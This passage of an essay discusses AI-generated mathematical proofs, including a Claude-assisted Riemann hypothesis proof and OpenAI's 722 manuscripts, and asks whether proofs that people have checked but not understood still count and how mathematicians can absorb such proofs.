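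The kernel checked the new version from scratch, so the cuts did not damage the argument. The ratio also shows that the original's size came almost entirely from the way Claude had written it, not from the theorem. The same was true of the 200-terabyte proof for the Pythagorean triples, but finding that out took ten years instead of five days. At a line a minute for eight hours a day, reading the original proof would take nearly a century, while the short version would take about five months.

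That does not mean the short version is 229 times easier to understand. Sernau's team also made a version for people to read, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. The extra lines presumably give smaller steps and intermediate results that only human readers need. A single word of Lean can also stand for a long calculation, as `ring` did for the sums of squares. A reader who has never studied automorphic forms would understand little of either version, so the five months would have to come after some years of training.

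Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that mathematicians working together could get a proof in ordinary mathematical language below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000, HeadTopics reports. Two long versions already exist, one of 1,687 pages and one of 1,155 by Bartosz Naskręcki. AI wrote much of both, and no independent mathematician has reviewed either in full. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 129 pages, but it cited decades of earlier papers.

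In an early sign of reuse, the company Axiom announced on November 29 that it had extended the method to counterparts of the zeta function for some larger number systems. Its formal proof takes three published theorems as axioms, and Root.cz notes that someone still has to confirm that the Lean versions match the originals. Since Axiom builds AI systems, the extension may be weak evidence of how much people have understood.

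### Whether an unread proof counts

For about a year and a half before the announcement, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel if AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted and no human understood. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises the answers. Buzzard imagined pressing a button and getting a billion lines that defined one function after another with no explanation, and found the idea funny. Jordan Ellenberg said he would not consider 20 billion tokens of Lean that nobody could read a proof of the hypothesis. De Moura thought such a proof would be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, provided people had checked the statement and several kernels had accepted the proof.

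Ellenberg and de Moura disagree less than they seem to, because de Moura was describing what it takes to know that the hypothesis is true, while Ellenberg was describing what he wants from a proof. Alex Kontorovich made Ellenberg's point most directly. He said he does mathematics because he wants to understand, so he would respond to a huge proof by asking how it worked. He added that people need rigorous proofs because intuition is sometimes wrong, but that using a proof to confirm one's understanding is different from having that understanding.

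Daniel Litt made the most useful distinction, between a proof that its author has explained badly and one so complicated that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. Many mathematicians would try to decipher the first kind, and AI could help. The second kind, Litt said, would make mathematicians surer of something they already believed but would hardly change their working lives.

When Alpöge released his files, nobody could tell which kind of proof this was. The evidence since then strongly suggests that it was understandable but badly explained. Within two weeks there was a version that one person could read in months, a 15-step outline and a short proof of the reduction. Some step in the middle may still rest on a calculation with no illuminating reason behind it, as the figure 7,825 seems to. Terence Tao cited the four-colour theorem as a warning that solving a problem does not always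 bring a clear explanation.

De Moura expected people to make progress by dividing a proof into pieces and studying them one at a time. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hoped that AI would become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. Both are now happening. Claude wrote the explanations that accompany the shortened code, and Holtz had help from ChatGPT. But no kernel checks explanations, so readers still have to test them by using them to prove something new.

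After the announcement, mathematicians argued over whether Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Andrew Granville thought Alpöge should first have written an account people could understand, and that Maksym Radziwiłł objected that the proof did not answer the question "why?" Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge using Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's view, Alpöge had found the right book and taken it off the shelf, and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional way.

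Conrad has a point about responsibility. Scholze answered the liquid tensor team's questions throughout their project, but Alpöge could not have done that for the parts Claude had worked out. Still, waiting to release the proof would have delayed the checking, the shortening and Rubinstein's outline, and other people did most of that work. A better criticism is that Anthropic could have cut the code to 76,000 lines before the release, since doing so took only five days.

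The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge will receive its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly, and expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler proof.

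## OpenAI's October 2026 papers: more proofs than people can absorb

The Riemann hypothesis is so famous that people produced a shorter proof and several explanations within two weeks of Alpöge's release. Few theorems attract that much effort. Six weeks before Alpöge's release, OpenAI had released hundreds of new results on a single day. Even if people can understand any one AI proof, they may not be able to understand proofs as fast as AI produces them.

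### What OpenAI released

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that most attempts used a single prompt, which told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was open. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

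OpenAI presented the manuscripts as raw research data, not finished papers. About 42% of the main results have Lean code (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

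Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors people had found. Andrew Sutherland, who later recorded the checks on the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable. He worried about the ones without Lean code, where a serious error could go unnoticed until a specialist looked.

Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in number theory and thought seven of them relevant. Lean had checked one of those seven. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming, at about 40 pages.

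If a specialist needs two working weeks, or 80 hours, to understand a result well enough to explain it, the 372 families would take about 30,000 hours, or 15 years of one person's full-time work. The model produced them in about 1,100 hours of computing, not counting failed attempts. The two weeks are a guess, but even several times as much work would be manageable for a profession with tens of thousands of members. However, perhaps only a few dozen people can read any given paper, and specialists in other fields can't take over when they are busy. If OpenAI released this many results every month, understanding a year's worth would take 180 years of one person's full-time work.

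Mathematicians' reactions varied widely. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power, not of scholarship. It said that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" (quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*).

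The association is right that OpenAI left most of the reading to other people. But nobody has to read the papers, and keeping them private would have deprived specialists who wanted them. Alex Townsend of Cornell made the more practical criticism that OpenAI should have started by releasing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have held back the three it withdrew.

### A result that people absorbed quickly

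OpenAI's result of May 20, 2026, on Erdős's unit-distance problem had a very different reception. If *n* points form a square grid, surprisingly many pairs can be exactly one unit apart, because some numbers are sums of two squares in more than one way, a fact that goes back to Diophantus. For example, 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting both orders and all signs. If we shrink the grid until that distance is 1, we get nearly 8*n* pairs, because counting 16 neighbours for every point counts each pair twice. The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, gives each such point 32 neighbours and the grid nearly 16*n* pairs.

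Multiplying in more primes raises the number of neighbours, but it also requires a much larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. OpenAI's model refuted this with an infinite family of arrangements that have about *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes.

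Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and noted that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People substantially improved the result within weeks, which is good evidence that they understood the proof, because they had to use its ideas and not just check them.

They also had a much better starting point than readers had in October, because five mathematicians published a shorter proof on the day of the announcement and so must have studied the result beforehand. At five people per family, doing the same for 372 families would have taken 1,860 people, if nobody worked on more than one.

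### From 49 pages to half a page

The most celebrated October result is the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that no zero of the zeta function has real part 1. They later ruled out zeros a little to the left of that line too, but the margin shrank with height (the size of the imaginary part). At a height of 10¹⁰⁰ it was only about a thousandth wide. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that some fixed margin works at every height.

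kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* explains that one of OpenAI's manuscripts proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and that a second gave the weaker limit of 11/12. The real parts of the non-trivial zeros are symmetric about 1/2, so the first result places them all between 1/8 and 7/8.

This greatly improves what mathematicians could prove about the primes. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. If we ignore smaller factors, a limit of 7/8 means that Gauss's formula for this number is off by at most about 10⁸⁸, compared with 10⁵¹ under the full hypothesis.

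The same kind of limit for Dirichlet L-functions is enough to find square roots in clock arithmetic quickly without relying on chance. The usual method starts from a number that is not a square. On a clock of 73 hours, for example, 2 is a square because 32² = 1,024 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 73, and 3 is a square because 21² = 441 leaves remainder 3. The number 4 is also a square, but 5 is not. Half of the numbers from 1 to 72 are not squares, so random guesses soon find one. Trying 2, 3, 4 and so on in order avoids chance, but it is sure to be fast only if the first non-square comes early, which the new limit guarantees.

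Alex Kontorovich said a person who had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would have received an instant Fields Medal. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, however, called the papers horribly written and said any mathematics journal would reject them outright, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. OpenAI had people edit the 11/12 paper to make it more readable.

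Within weeks, Radziwiłł said he had reduced a 49-page argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante. The magazine does not describe what he cut, so it is unclear whether the half-page is a complete proof for specialists or a summary of the plan. A summary seems more likely, because half a page holds about 300 words, and a proof that short would have to cite earlier work for almost every step.

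Either version would rely on what Radziwiłł already knew. He and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech had developed some of the techniques behind the proof. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, thought the proof combined many ideas that people had "toyed with" but had not had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). A newcomer would need many pages to learn a technique that a specialist can refer to by name.

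This case supports the abstraction argument, but only for results that use concepts people already have. It also shows how quickly a theorem can lose importance. Alpöge's release surpassed OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result after 45 days, so anyone who wanted only the best limit on the zeros no longer needed OpenAI's proof. The ideas in that proof may still be useful, since Keating's first impression was that Alpöge and Claude had done something completely different.

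### Papers that readers gave up on

Other readers got much less from AI papers. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a senior colleague had tried to read the October paper on a problem he had long found especially interesting. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that he found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a referee. In August, Youness Lamzouri, of the University of Lorraine, gave up after two hours on a paper by Claude about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. He thought it had some merit but found it too complicated and "not human".

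Henry Yuen had a mixed experience with a result from OpenAI's August release. It concerns players who share quantum entanglement and play many copies of a game at once. If they can win one copy with probability 0.9, one might expect their probability of winning all 100 copies to be about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 38,000. In 2016 Yuen proved that the probability falls as the number of copies grows, but his proof guaranteed only a much slower fall than this. OpenAI's model proved that the probability falls exponentially.

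In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, and expects to need some time to digest it. He is pleased that the proof begins where his own paper stopped and goes further with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know. He finds OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

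These reports are weak evidence that the ideas are too hard for people to understand. Two hours is a short time to spend on a research paper, and Yuen could already say where the new techniques came from. In Litt's terms, the papers may be badly explained rather than too complicated. The four-colour theorem is a better example of a result that is hard to absorb, because people have worked on it for fifty years. Nobody can yet say whether any of the October results is as hard to absorb.

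A more immediate danger is that nobody tries to understand the proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a public database of Erdős's problems that already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has volunteered to check many of these proofs, and some of the people who submitted them have admitted that they are not qualified to check them. The results that people did digest, such as the unit-distance result, were about problems that experts already cared about, so they are little evidence of what will happen to the hundreds of others.

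If people keep falling behind in reading new proofs, mathematics could split into a smaller part that they have absorbed and a larger part that they can only look up. They could still use theorems from the larger part, as mathematicians used the certified Riemann hypothesis, but that was easy because they had spent decades working out its consequences. A certificate doesn't help someone who doesn't know that an obscure theorem exists or can't see that it applies to their problem.

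### What people want from a proof

The topologist William Thurston gave the best-known account of why understanding matters in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with whether the proof was correct, and that people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand why.

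Early in his career, Thurston also proved dramatic theorems about *foliations*, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than the field could absorb them. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some advised students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of good questions remained, and he partly blamed the departures on his own papers, which relied on background and insights that few readers shared. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time teaching people the concepts they needed, and that field grew.

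This precedent suggests that a flood of proofs can reduce understanding even if every proof is correct. It also suggests that more explanation could remedy this, since the two fields differed in how much effort Thurston put into explaining his work.

In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a machine that immediately tells its user whether any mathematical statement is true. Church and Turing had shown that no such machine can exist, but Rav used it to ask what mathematicians would lose if they had one. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, summarises the answer: proofs carry methods, concepts and connections to other problems, and a theorem is only the visible part of all this.

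One of Rav's examples was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. While working on such questions, Viggo Brun invented a new kind of sieve, a method for estimating how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of small primes. He used it to prove that the reciprocals of the twin primes have a finite sum, the one Nicely was calculating when he found the Pentium fault. A machine that only answered whether Goldbach's conjecture was true would not have given Brun this method.

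Today's combinations of language models and proof checkers differ in an important way from PYTHIAGORA, Rav's machine, which gives only a verdict. They write out a proof, from which people can extract methods. Radziwiłł, for example, could shorten a proof only because there was a written one to work from. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) overlooks this difference when it says that these systems have now made PYTHIAGORA real. The October model also left about ten in eleven of its problems without a published result.

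Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that a proof can be correct without having epistemic value, and vice versa. They call a proof "correct" if someone can translate it into a formal proof, and say it has "epistemic value" if it does what mathematicians need proofs to do. A formal proof that teaches nobody anything would be correct but lack epistemic value. Some incorrect proofs have been extremely valuable, such as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, whose plan was used in later proofs.

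Weatherall and Wolfson give convincing examples of valuable mistakes, but they go too far in concluding that merely generating correct proofs does not contribute to mathematics. The certified Riemann proof turned many conditional theorems into unconditional ones before people could explain it. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, takes a more moderate position. He would be very interested if AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, but would not consider the work finished until he understood why the answer was true.

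When they set out Rav's argument, Weatherall and Wolfson add that automated provers are not the kind of thing that can have new ideas. That claim is hard to defend now that Claude has come up with a chain of √*X* theta lifts.

The mathematician David Bessis has pointed out that rewards in mathematics depend on theorems even when the most valuable work lies elsewhere. As Idrissi explains, proving a hard theorem has been a public sign of achievement, including the less visible work of creating the concepts needed to state it. If a machine can prove the theorem, a proof is no longer a sign of that achievement. Tao made a similar point in March 2026, saying that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between old areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous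 problem*.

### What a machine's proof leaves out

Tao divides the solution of a problem into five stages. The last column below applies them to the October papers.

| Stage | What has to happen | The October papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a proof | About three hours of computing per result |
| Verification | A proof checker or an expert confirms it | Lean code for about 42% of main results |
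| Explanation | Someone writes a clear account | Very uneven |
| Digestion | Specialists accept it and use it in their own work | Under way for some famous results |
| Incorporation | Textbooks present it in its best form | Usually takes years |

In August, Tao predicted "proof indigestion", in which AI would produce proofs faster than people could verify them, verified proofs would pile up without readable accounts, and referees would be overloaded. By November all three problems had begun. More than half of the main results in the October release had no Lean code, and specialists complained about the writing. Lehalle reports that several journals had stopped considering new manuscripts because automated submissions had overwhelmed them.

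Clearer writing would help, but Tao warns that a proof can also be too smooth. When people write up a proof, they often leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apology, a very careful lemma or a change of notation. He calls this "natural friction", which shows readers where to slow down. As a young man he filled a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers. On a Lean forum he said that a human proof is surrounded by a "penumbra" of further insight, which a machine-generated proof may lack even if it passes every check.

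Readers less determined than Tao probably gave up on Bourgain's paper, so it would be a mistake to value difficulty for its own sake. AI papers are already hard to read, often in the wrong places. Tao observes that they cover trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly. Readers need to know which steps are hard and why, and an author can tell them in plain words.

Lehalle suggests that a paper should state why its authors chose the problem and the angle, and divide the argument where readers can see which links are weak and which are strong. A weak link keeps the result from being stronger, so it shows where to work next. People can reuse a strong link elsewhere, such as the rule for norms in the proof about sums of two squares. The one-word proof `ring` shows no links.

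The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers has emphasised that finished human proofs also commonly omit the moves that led to their discovery, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes. Human authors can usually answer questions about those moves later. An AI company could go further, because it can record every false start its model writes down, but OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Fuller records might be unreadable in raw form, but people could search them for approaches that had failed.

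Similarly, Sutherland said OpenAI should also publish the thousands of problems its model had not solved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Tao has suggested mathematicians could use AI to attempt thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically. They might learn, for example, which kinds of problem known methods can solve and which need new ones. No single proof provides this kind of understanding, and mathematicians can't gain it if only the successes are public. In the same article Litt, who is generally hopeful, said AI was changing how people do mathematics even by solving easy problems.

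### AI as an explainer

AI can also do some of the explaining. It shortened the Riemann code and found a readable proof about Pythagorean triples. Superinteressante reports that when Bryce Kerr, of the University of New South Wales, approaches an AI-written paper, he first asks an AI model for the new ideas and the overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, and Tao discussed it with a chatbot, which he also had check some of the calculations. When ChatGPT gave Gowers a rambling argument, he asked it to rewrite the argument as a traditional paper.

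People can ask such a system the same question repeatedly, at any hour, and get an answer suited to what they already know. Nobody who writes a difficult paper could do that for every reader. AI may also get better at finding the concepts that make proofs short. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)).

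The explanations are not yet reliable. Idrissi often asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, but finds that they may devote several paragraphs to elementary details and mention the main point only in passing. He has them look for errors in one another's arguments, but doesn't count their agreement as confirmation because they tend to make the same mistakes. Lee asked a public OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the prominent October results, and it called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Lee's test shows that at least one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol or the OpenAI model that produced the result, was wrong, but not which.

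Even a correct explanation may leave someone with only a feeling of understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices work.

There is little direct evidence about mathematicians who learn new proofs from AI, but experiments with students suggest that learning depends largely on whether the student or the AI does the work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without the chatbot. They did not realise they had learned less. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers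 instead of full answers. They scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues found a clearer benefit in the same year. Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class on the same material. But in both experiments, teachers already understood the material and knew which hints would help. Nobody has that knowledge of a proof an AI system has just found. Kerr's habit of filling in the details himself is sensible because it leaves him part of the work and soon shows him what he has not understood.

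Tao proposes a stricter test, that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would also count a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a machine has verified it. A talk is a good test because the audience can ask questions the speaker has not prepared for. But as a rule for publication it seems too strict, since it would have held back the Riemann proof. The rule would also be slow to apply, because a weekly seminar with one talk on each of the October families would take about seven years.
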